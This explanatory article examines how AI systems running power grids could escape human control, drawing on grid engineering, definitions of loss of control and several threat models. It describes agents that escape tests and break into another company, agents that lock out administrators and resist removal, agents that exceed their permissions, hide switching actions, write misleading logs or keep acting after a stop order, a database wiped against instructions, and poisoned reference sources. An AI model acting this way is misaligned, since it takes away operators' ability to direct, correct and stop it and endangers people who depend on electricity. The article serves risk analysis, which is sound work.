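# Why some observers take seriously the loss of control over AI systems that run power grids

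## The scenario, and how a power grid is run

The loss of control over AI systems that run a power grid is a hypothetical scenario in the study of AI risk. In this scenario, an AI system directs the production and flow of electricity toward ends that its operators did not choose, and continues after people try to stop it. No such event has occurred. Some observers take the possibility seriously, while others regard it as science fiction. A grid is a good test case because it is critical infrastructure, meaning a system whose failure would seriously harm a society, and because engineers have documented in detail how grids work and fail.

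In one possible scenario, a grid operator, the organisation that keeps supply and demand in balance on a high-voltage network, hands more of its decisions to AI systems each year because they work faster than staff and cost less. The systems turn out to pursue a goal the operator did not intend. More electricity and more computers would help them achieve it, so they send power to data centres that run more copies of their software and ration power elsewhere. By the time staff understand what is happening, their commands no longer take effect, and nobody has practised running the network by hand for years. Cities go without power for weeks, and many people die.

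Five premises have to hold for all of that to happen:

1. Control: AI systems come to direct a grid, either because operators hand it to them or because the systems break in.
2. Ends: they pursue something their operators did not intend.
3. Resources: this leads them to steer electricity or equipment toward their own ends.
4. Recovery: people cannot take control back in time.
5. Harm: the result is catastrophic.

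The full scenario can be no more likely than the least likely of these premises, and is probably a good deal less likely. If each premise had an even chance given the ones before it (numbers for illustration only), all five together would have a chance of about 3 percent. But a disaster could still happen if one of the premises were false. Every such system has an objective, the quantity that its developers have it maximise or minimise, and a system with a badly chosen objective could black out a region without gathering anything for itself. The Resources premise would then be false, but the other four would still hold. Definitions of "loss of control" differ mainly in how strict a version of the Recovery premise they require.

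Big Think's *Should we turn the electricity grid over to AI?* describes a more hopeful scenario, set in California in August 2048, two weeks into a heat wave. An AI system detects smoke in satellite images and alerts the operators, who send a drone to look. The system identifies the substations threatened by the fire and suggests several responses. The operators choose to reroute power and draw on an energy store and thousands of customers' car and home batteries. A substation burns, but the lights stay on. Nearly all of these elements also appear in the loss-of-control scenario, except that there the operators do not make the final choice. The article builds on eGridGPT, an AI assistant for control rooms from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, whose researchers see people as the decision-makers and the software as an adviser that might also carry out decisions. Big Think also reports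 a concern that such models could drift over time toward goals that conflict with supplying electricity to everyone, but does not explain how this would happen.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply as much electricity as customers are using at every instant. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003, lists continuous balance between generation and demand as the first of its seven key concepts of reliability.

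In a conventional power station, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a connected network turn in step. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy and they all slow down slightly; when customers draw less, the rotors speed up. Frequency, the number of times per second that the alternating current completes a cycle, reflects that shared speed and is nominally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. An engineer can therefore tell whether supply matches demand across the whole network by measuring the frequency almost anywhere on it.

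The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill while customers drain it. The energy stored in the spinning rotors, called inertia, can cover a shortfall for only seconds, which gives other controls time to act. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through power electronics and have no rotor synchronised with the grid. Their software can imitate inertia, with varying success according to NERC, so as these sources spread, software increasingly provides the response that rotors used to provide.

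Generators drop out every day somewhere on a large network, and the remaining plants make up the difference. For a blackout to happen, one failure must cause the next. If a heavily loaded line drops out, its current moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and drop out too. The 2003 blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with some 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* recounts one hypothesis, that the blackout spread because protective devices responded to enormous power flows as if they were short circuits and shut down lines that had no fault.

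Spain and Portugal went dark on 28 April 2025 by another route: the voltage ran too high. Voltage on a high-voltage network depends partly on reactive power, the share of the current that surges back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Some equipment absorbs reactive power and so holds voltage down. When that equipment disconnects, voltage rises, and more generators disconnect to protect themselves. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence:

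| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic schemes cut off blocks of customers. This is the standard remedy for a power shortage, but it does not lower an excessive voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and about 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff switched them by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

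ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the event to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that shut themselves off. AI was not among them. The case matters for the AI scenario because it gives a figure for how little time people may have once a cascade begins, which bears on Recovery. It also shows how ordinary, slow decisions about settings and limits can take effect all at once. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the rules or did not suit the system's needs, and that Spain's upper voltage limit on its 400-kilovolt network, 435 kilovolts compared with Portugal's 420, left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.

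### The layers of control, from fastest to slowest

A power grid has several layers of control, which differ in how fast they act, who owns them and how much they depend on a control room.

Protection relays act fastest, disconnecting equipment automatically within a fraction of a second when readings leave safe limits. A relay detects a fault, such as a line touching a tree, and signals a circuit breaker to open, without needing approval from a control room. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes this job from that of control systems, which adjust voltages and flows to keep them within limits. *Line protective relays suitable for systems with a high penetration of unconventional sources* reports a fault on a 40-mile, 345-kilovolt line where the relays gave the order to trip after 0.8 milliseconds and the breakers cleared the fault after about 24. Many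 relays take longer than these exceptionally quick ones, but they still act too fast for a person to do the job. The company that owns a line or a power station normally owns its relays and chooses their settings.

Governors act next, working like cruise control in a car. Each one senses the frequency at its own generator and feeds the turbine more or less energy within milliseconds to seconds. At the typical sensitivity NERC gives, a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 Hz, would change a generator's output by its full capacity, so an error of 0.1 Hz changes the output of a 600-MW unit by about 20 MW. Governors belong to the plant owners and, like relays, act on local readings. They stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. If the frequency falls too far, under-frequency relays start cutting off customers in blocks agreed beforehand.

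The control room enters with automatic generation control, a program that the grid operator runs. It collects readings every two to six seconds and sends signals to selected plants to raise or lower output, with most of the effect arriving over one to ten minutes. The quantity it works on is called area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is:

area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

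B is how much the area has agreed to help steady the frequency, written as a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 Hz. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW but 310 MW is flowing in, B is −50, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW. The second is 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. Subtracting the second from the first gives −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more even though the frequency is slightly above 60 Hz, because it is taking more from its neighbours than it agreed to.

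A computer already works toward a set objective on the grid all day, without a person approving each signal. Unlike the AI in the scenario, this program only pushes one number toward zero, and an engineer can check its objective by hand.

Dispatch is the slower process of deciding, usually every few minutes, how much each power plant and battery should produce. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) places it among the actions that replace the fast reserves once a disturbance has used them up. Economic dispatch is an optimisation problem. A solver looks for the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand plus losses, without exceeding any plant's range, changing its output faster than it can manage, or overheating a line. If demand is 400 MW, and a cheap plant can produce up to 300 MW and an expensive one up to 200 MW, the solver assigns them 300 and 100 MW. If the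 line from the cheap plant can carry only 250 MW, it assigns them 250 and 150 MW. Real solvers do this for hundreds of plants at once, and whoever sets the costs and limits decides, in effect, what the grid is run to achieve.

People and programs decide hours or days ahead which plants to start up, which lines to take out of service for repair and how much reserve to hold. Plant owners and traders arrange most of the buying and selling, and the grid operator checks that the network can carry the resulting power flows. Control room staff can also step in within minutes by phoning a plant, switching a line or ordering customers to be disconnected.

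Who counts as the grid operator depends on the place. North America has four large networks, each in effect a separate electrical island. Within them, balancing authorities match supply to demand in their own areas, and reliability coordinators oversee wider regions. Texas has a single balancing authority, ERCOT, which manages the flow of power to more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT owns neither the plants nor the lines. The eastern and western networks each have many balancing authorities. In much of Europe, a national company both owns and operates the high-voltage lines. "Directing a grid" could therefore mean anything from setting the output of one area's plants to controlling every layer of operation across a continent, and the Control premise is much easier to satisfy in the narrow sense than in the broad one.

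### Three kinds of software called AI

In this field, "AI" can mean at least three kinds of program, and an argument that applies to one may not apply to another.

Forecasting and optimisation programs are the oldest of these systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, a survey of the field, traces machine learning on the grid back to short-term demand forecasting with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from past data. The optimisers that solve dispatch often involve no learning. A forecasting program uses weather and past consumption to predict demand, and an optimiser uses costs and limits to produce a schedule. Either can be badly wrong, and a wrong forecast can leave an operator short of plants on a cold evening. But each program does one calculation and stops, with no means of looking for another way to get its result accepted.

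Reinforcement learning controllers learn by trial and error, usually in a simulated grid. The controller tries an action, such as cutting off a block of customers during a voltage dip, and receives a score that its developers have defined. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists one such system for grids, called High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control. A controller of this sort suits the fast layers because it can respond in far less time than a person needs to read an alarm. However, its developers do not write the rule it ends up following, and they may find that rule hard to work out from its internal numbers.

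AI agents are the newest of the three. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions, and current agents run on large language models. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities based on the tokens before it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this procedure enforces the laws of circuits or the operating limits of a power line. A model can therefore write a fluent dispatch report for a schedule that would overload equipment, with false figures that look just like true ones.

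Their remedy is to have the language model interpret a request, plan the steps and explain the outcome, while a trusted solver does the calculation. A separate check then compares the result with physical and operating limits before any figure reaches the operator. On a test of electric-car charging, an agent that called a solver matched the best possible schedule, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet. On a harder task, repairing a simulated network after equipment failures, Rojas and colleagues' agent fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3 percent. An operator could not leave the network to an agent with that record, although the result covers only one design and the field changes from month to month.

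The check guards against schedules that are physically impossible or break the operating rules, but it offers much less protection against schedules that nobody wanted. An order that keeps a data centre at full power and cuts off a suburb can stay within every line and voltage limit, and it would pass unless someone had written the suburb's priority into the conditions. This gap matters more for the Ends premise than the arithmetic errors do, and better solvers will not fix it.

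Researchers are meanwhile giving agents a larger role. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that only supply analysis to agents that coordinate whole workflows in planning, operations, energy management and power restoration after an outage. The kinds of software can also work together, as when an agent calls an optimiser that relies on a forecast. The table sets out what each kind could do if an operator gave it the necessary access.

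| Layer | Forecasting and optimisation | Reinforcement-learning controllers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays (fractions of a second) | Help engineers to choose settings | Order emergency disconnections alongside the relays | Draft or change settings; too slow to trip a breaker |
| Automatic generation control (seconds to minutes) | Predict short swings in demand | Send the raise and lower signals | Watch alarms and adjust the program's parameters |
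| Dispatch (minutes) | Compute the cheapest workable schedule | Charge and discharge batteries, steady the voltage | Set up the solver, read its result, issue instructions |
| Scheduling and human decisions (minutes to days) | Forecast weather and demand, pick plants to start | Little | Plan repairs, write procedures, brief the staff |

An AI agent that needs several seconds to compose an answer is too slow to replace a relay. But relays act on settings that someone entered months earlier, so an agent with permission to edit those settings could still affect the fastest layer of control. In Spain, unsuitable settings helped bring down a network in under half a minute. Divided ownership is a stronger obstacle than speed. An agent in one balancing authority's control room would not control the line owners' relays or the dispatch of neighbouring areas unless those organisations had also connected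 it or it had gained access on its own.

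## What counts as losing control of a grid

Suppose an AI system that runs a fleet of grid batteries keeps sending orders after its operators tell it to stop, and engineers need six hours to cut it off. Some definitions would count those six hours as a loss of control, while others would not, because the engineers eventually succeeded.

### Whether control has to be beyond regaining

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU AI Act, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used a stricter definition, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people have "no clear path to regaining control". RAND, a US research institute, described it in 2025 as human oversight failing to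 adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compared these and other definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, has since defined loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ..." (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

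The battery case meets the EU and UN wordings because nobody could reliably stop the system for six hours. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's 2025 wording, because the engineers had a way to regain control and used it. Whether it meets RAND's wording depends largely on how serious the consequences were.

The broad definitions can include too much. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU definition could cover past incidents, such as a coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions, or an OpenAI agent that bought an item when asked only to find the cheapest one. They argue against that reading because the EU code also classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. It includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its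 programming, which, read literally, would include a demand forecaster with a bug.

People can agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about whether it counts as loss of control. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. His example was a group of OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test that summer and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes the incident more cautiously, as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. The incident would not qualify under the International AI Safety Report's 2025 standard, because people stopped it.

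The EU, RAND and International AI Safety Report definitions also apply only to general-purpose AI. They cover an agent built on a large language model but not a reinforcement-learning controller that can only steady voltage, even if that controller locks staff out for a month. The UN panel's "autonomous AI system" would cover both, so it fits a grid better, since specialised controllers suit the fast layers best.

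None of the four definitions sets a time limit, which is a serious omission for a grid. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, says people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the task allows. It cites an incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by agents it was testing and isolated the machines within an hour. That was soon enough in that case, but the 2025 cascade in Spain and Portugal took 24 seconds. Staff with a stop button that takes ten minutes to work can control a repair schedule but not an automatic voltage controller.

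The same article's test for loss of control does not depend on the system's intentions. This is sensible because operators can check whether their orders take effect without knowing what the system was trying to do. For a grid, the most useful definition is therefore that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in the time they have. Whether they can regain control later is a separate question that largely determines how bad the event becomes.

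### Active and passive loss

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active and passive loss of control. The loss is active when the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

Loss of control would be active if an agent kept switching lines through a second account after the control room had suspended the agent. Passive loss of control might begin when staff who approve hundreds of recommended switching orders per shift gradually stop reading them. Some years later, the engineers who knew how to run the network by hand have retired. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment extend this pattern from one workplace to a whole society.

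Passive loss is hard to date because, as Stix and colleagues describe it, loss of control may happen gradually. Operators might find out only when they tried to intervene. Definitions that look alike also treat passive loss differently. Staff who could overrule the system but never check it still have the ability that the EU code refers to, but not the oversight that RAND refers to. They lose the ability too once nobody remembers the manual procedures.

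### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean when they describe loss of control concretely. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome and that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Because only two of the scenarios with cost estimates concern infrastructure, this literature offers little to check a grid scenario against.

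Stix and colleagues then propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from the US government's thresholds for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation.

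On a grid, an agent that starts the wrong plants for an hour until an operator overrules it would be a deviation. If cities lost power for weeks but engineers eventually restored the network, that would be a bounded loss. A blackout on one grid could hardly be a strict loss by itself, so the grid scenario belongs in the middle category. A scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss also belongs there. In it, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, people take the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.

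The scheme rates both the severity of a loss of control and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. One weakness is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so their chart does not separate them. On a grid the two can differ a great deal. One controller might black out a region for a day and then be easy to switch off, while another might divert a little power for years and be very hard to remove.

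The $1.4 billion threshold is also debatable. It comes from a US assessment's $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation, but the same assessment sets the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million. Stix and colleagues also infer from the absence of smaller scenarios that the term does not cover smaller events. But people who write scenarios tend to choose disasters, so they may have left out smaller events that the term does cover.

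The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades warning signs as well as outcomes, using five warning levels above a baseline of zero. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They watch for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only appeared correct in training, and drift over time. The grid examples in the table are invented.

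| Level | Main criteria | Possible example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere | Agents work as intended in tests and in use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | An agent in a simulated control room hides an error |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies with the same finding | One utility's agent exceeds its permissions once |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments | Agents at several utilities exceed their permissions in the same way |
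| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Agents conceal unauthorised switching and customers lose power |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail and harm occurs at scale, or effects cascade through critical infrastructure | Staff cannot stop an agent that is blacking out a region |

The lower levels depend mostly on how widely a behaviour has appeared, while the upper two also depend on harm. If one utility's agent set off a cascading blackout in pursuit of a misaligned goal, an isolated incident at Level 2 could therefore reach Level 5 within minutes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but they also warn that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

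One scale for loss of control includes a threshold beyond which only destructive measures can restore a system to a safe state. In a control room, operators might have to cut power to the computers that run the AI system and lose whatever else those computers do.

### How a control loop fails

Safety engineers had a theory of lost control before AI researchers used the phrase. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book, control loops keep a machine or an organisation within safe limits, and accidents happen when those loops fail. Analysts use a procedure called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find the failures in advance. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out what could cause each one. A command can be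 unsafe because it is wrong, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or never comes.

In each loop, a controller makes decisions, an actuator carries them out on the controlled process, and a sensor reports the result. The controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the process's state.

Automatic generation control, the program that adjusts power plants every few seconds, is a convenient example because its arithmetic is so simple. In NERC's example, an area that had bought 300 MW was taking in 310 MW at 60.01 Hz and needed to generate 5 MW more. Now suppose a faulty meter reports 40 MW too little, so that the program works with imports of 270 MW:

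area control error = (−270 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = 30 + 5 = 35 MW

A positive error means too much generation, so the program signals plants to cut output by 35 MW. Imports rise to 345 MW, but the meter reads 305 MW. Ignoring any small change in frequency, the calculated error is now zero, even though the area is generating 40 MW less than it should.

The program did what its engineers wrote it to do; only the sensor failed. Even with a working meter, the loop could fail at the actuator if a broken communications link kept the signal from reaching a plant. The process model would be wrong if the program still listed a plant as available a minute after it had disconnected. The controller's own rule could also be at fault. For example, an AI system that replaced the program might learn to hold the error near zero by using a few batteries so heavily that they had no charge left for an emergency.

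The staff who supervise such a controller form a second loop, in which the AI system is the process under control. The same parts can fail there:

| Part of the loop | AI system controlling the grid | Staff controlling the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The objective omits something important, such as a hospital's priority | Nobody on shift has the training or authority to step in |
| Process model | The system has an outdated record of which plants are running | Staff think the system only gives advice when it is issuing orders |
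| Actuator | A plant does not receive or follow a command | A stop order does not reach every part of the system |
| Sensor | A meter gives a false reading | A screen freezes, or the AI system writes misleading logs |

Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical military example of a failed stop order. An operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments and the screen confirms it, but a software agent that the system had delegated work to keeps issuing changes through a separate service. Both the actuator and the sensor have failed, because the order did not stop the changes and the operator sees a false confirmation. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) considers detection the weaker point in general and argues that it has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

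Failures in the middle column of the table can cause people to lose control of the grid, and those in the right-hand column can cause them to lose control of the AI system. Either can happen without the other. Staff might be unable to stop an AI system that is still supplying customers with power as normal, which would be loss of control by the UN panel's definition. Barrett and colleagues note that some writers count this as a harm in itself, but that writers more commonly treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. The full grid scenario requires both an AI system that runs the grid badly and staff who cannot stop it.

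Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple loop with one controller. They set aside AI alignment and consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. A real grid has many controllers with different owners, so a full analysis would be much larger than the table. STPA would also be most useful in such an analysis, because it can reveal dangers that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended.

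### Malfunctions, attacks and deliberate choices

Loss of control is a condition that can result from a malfunction, a misconfiguration, a cyberattack or a company's decision, but any of these can also cause trouble on a grid without leading to it. If a forecasting program crashes, for example, staff can restart it or manage without it. Stix and colleagues still include malfunctions that involve no misaligned goal among the possible triggers of loss of control. They are right to, because a fault could also disable the means of stopping the system. The same applies to a misconfiguration, such as an engineer entering a wrong limit.

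In a cyberattack by people, control of the grid passes from the operator to the attackers, so an AI system that obeys them is still under human control. Control would be lost if the attackers released an agent that they could not call back. A company that tells its dispatch system to favour data centres over homes has also kept control, however much harm it does, and a regulator can order it to stop. The company would begin to lose control if it could no longer change the instruction.

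Four cases show how these distinctions apply in practice. The official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working about two hours before the power went out. Staff did not realise this for more than an hour, and in the meantime they worked from an outdated picture of the network. They lost control of the grid because their sensor and then their process model failed. The software was a simple alarm program, and no AI system was issuing commands. The case therefore supports the idea that control room staff can lose control without noticing, but it is not evidence about misaligned AI.

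In July 2024, data centres in Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. NERC's review traced this to a fault on a high-voltage line, which caused a series of voltage dips. The data centres' protective equipment then switched them to backup power, as designed, and any AI software running inside the buildings played no part in that decision. The danger came from many devices working as intended at the same time, which is the sort of interaction that STPA is good for finding.

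The consultancy Gartner forecast in 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure. Such a shutdown would meet the broad definitions of loss of control if the wrong setting also blocked staff's commands, even though the AI system had no goal of its own. It would be an expensive misconfiguration rather than a loss of control if staff could switch the system off and run the equipment by hand in time.

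The outages of November 2026 show how quickly people can attribute a failure to AI. On 12 November a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services worldwide, and the next day a communications failure stopped flight departures across the United States for nearly five hours. Problems at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase followed. None of these was a power grid failure. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" as the cause, meaning AI programs that rewrite code too fast for older systems to cope. He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). The headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) made this second-hand theory sound more certain than was justified.

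In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a more ordinary fault, a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The head of the Federal Aviation Administration said there was no evidence of anything related to AI. His investigators had not yet established the root cause, but they were looking at equipment that received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and at a site in Arkansas where a contractor had installed a new router. People could still intervene, and blocking that site and one in Texas helped stabilise the network.

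*Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a smaller role for AI. In its account, AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and rushed fixes raise the risk of accidents. If so, AI may have contributed to some of the malfunctions, but people still decided how fast to install the fixes.

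## Whether AI systems will come to control grids

An AI system could gain control of a grid if an operator connects it to the controls or if it breaks into the operator's computers. So far, operators have given AI much more control over forecasts, batteries and household devices than over high-voltage networks. AI agents have broken into a simulated industrial network, though nobody was defending it.

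### Software that advises

In an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators, 70 percent reported using AI to plan and maintain their equipment, 54 percent to plan the grid's growth, and only 23 percent for daily operations such as demand forecasting. These figures count operators that use AI for each purpose, so they do not show how much any grid depends on it. According to *AI for the Grid*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that gives advice.

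Forecasting is the most familiar of these uses. Newer programs can predict demand for a single neighbourhood or building, and they estimate wind and solar output from detailed weather models. Other programs read documents. In 2025 California's grid operator planned a trial of Genie, a program from the software company OATI, to go through outage reports that staff would otherwise search by hand. Utilities can also use storm forecasts to decide where to trim trees and station repair crews.

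An AI program that only gives advice can come to control part of a grid without anyone deciding that it should. Operators have traditionally given each power line a fixed, cautious limit. A line can carry more on a cool, windy day than on a hot, still one, and AI programs now estimate the limit from local weather. The potential savings are large, because CSIS reports that congested lines cost the United States over $20 billion a year. In the earlier dispatch example, a 250-MW limit on one line made the solver take 250 MW from the cheap plant and 150 MW from the expensive one. If a program raises that limit to 280 MW, the solver takes 280 MW from the cheap plant and 120 MW from the expensive one. Both plants change their output because of the program's estimate, even though it gave them no orders. If the estimate is too high, the line may overheat.

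Such a program is advisory only if a person looks at each new limit before the solver uses it. A utility that updates thousands of limits every hour can hardly have someone check each one.

### Assistants that act with approval

Researchers are building control-room assistants that propose actions. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested one on a digital twin of the Greek high-voltage network, a software copy that draws on real measurements. An operator types a question, and a language model picks the analysis programs that do the calculations. The operator must approve any action that would have an effect outside the analysis.

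In 590 runs of a 118-task test, the main model chose the right tools 96.5 percent of the time and completed the task 93.7 percent of the time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the agent described earlier, which repaired 17 of 39 damaged networks. The assistant is a research prototype. Mylonas and colleagues list seven similar projects, several of which have run only on standard test networks or, in one case, an invented Texas grid. One helps staff to interpret alarms, and another trains a language model specifically for dispatch.

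At a success rate of 93.7 percent, about one task in 16 fails. An operator who handles 200 requests in a shift would see around 13 failures and 187 good results. Passive loss of control could easily begin under those conditions.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an assistant that consults manuals, incident reports and maps of the network. Someone tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The person on shift, who is tired and short of time and information, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. Other programs then reuse the wrong information, which makes the mistake harder to contain.

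That operator had the authority to refuse but did not use it. Counting the actions that need a signature would therefore understate how far a utility has handed decisions to AI. Measuring how often staff reject a recommendation, and whether they still catch errors planted by an examiner, would reveal more.

### Programs that act alone

Software operates most autonomously at the edges of the grid, where it controls equipment owned by customers and investors. Tesla's Autobidder decides when a large battery charges or discharges and submits bids to the electricity market. It has traded for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, which can supply 150 MW. Nobody approves each trade, but the battery's owner sets the strategy and the grid operator's dispatch program decides which bids to accept, so Autobidder controls only one participant in the market.

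A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries, electric cars, rooftop solar panels and thermostats, that a program coordinates as if they were a single power station. CSIS argues that only recent advances in AI make it practical to coordinate thousands or millions of devices in real time while respecting each household's preferences. The US Department of Energy has projected that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20 percent of peak demand by 2030.

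The three generation losses that opened the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal added up to 2,010 MW. Programs controlling about 400,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each could switch roughly the same amount on or off. That would not necessarily be enough to black out a country, because Spain's network was already struggling with its voltage and a healthy grid keeps reserves for the loss of a large plant. The devices would also belong to many competing companies. Still, a firm with a big enough fleet could disturb a grid without access to the control room.

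The modelled benefits of AI also come from the edge of the grid. RAND modelled one very cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid. Software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. A second program moved demand to cheaper times of day, which increased reserves and smoothed peaks but barely changed prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

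Results from one cold week are a poor guide to a whole year, since a program that saves heat helps most when heating demand is high. They are also a reason to doubt that economic pressure will lead operators to hand all control to AI systems. The large savings came from letting software run buildings while the grid operator kept control of dispatch, so a utility could get them without putting an AI system in charge of any power lines.

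### How a learning controller reroutes power

Grid operators could one day use reinforcement-learning controllers on the high-voltage network itself. The best-known test of this is a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which France's transmission operator, RTE, began in 2019. Entrants train an agent on a simulated grid where demand and weather change and equipment fails. Each step of the simulation represents five minutes. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded for several steps, and the run ends early if the agent can no longer supply every customer.

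The agent's cheapest option is changing how lines connect inside a substation. Many substations have two busbars, thick conductors that lines and generators plug into. Normally a switch joins them, and power divides among the outgoing lines according to how easily each carries it. An invented example shows what happens when the switch opens.

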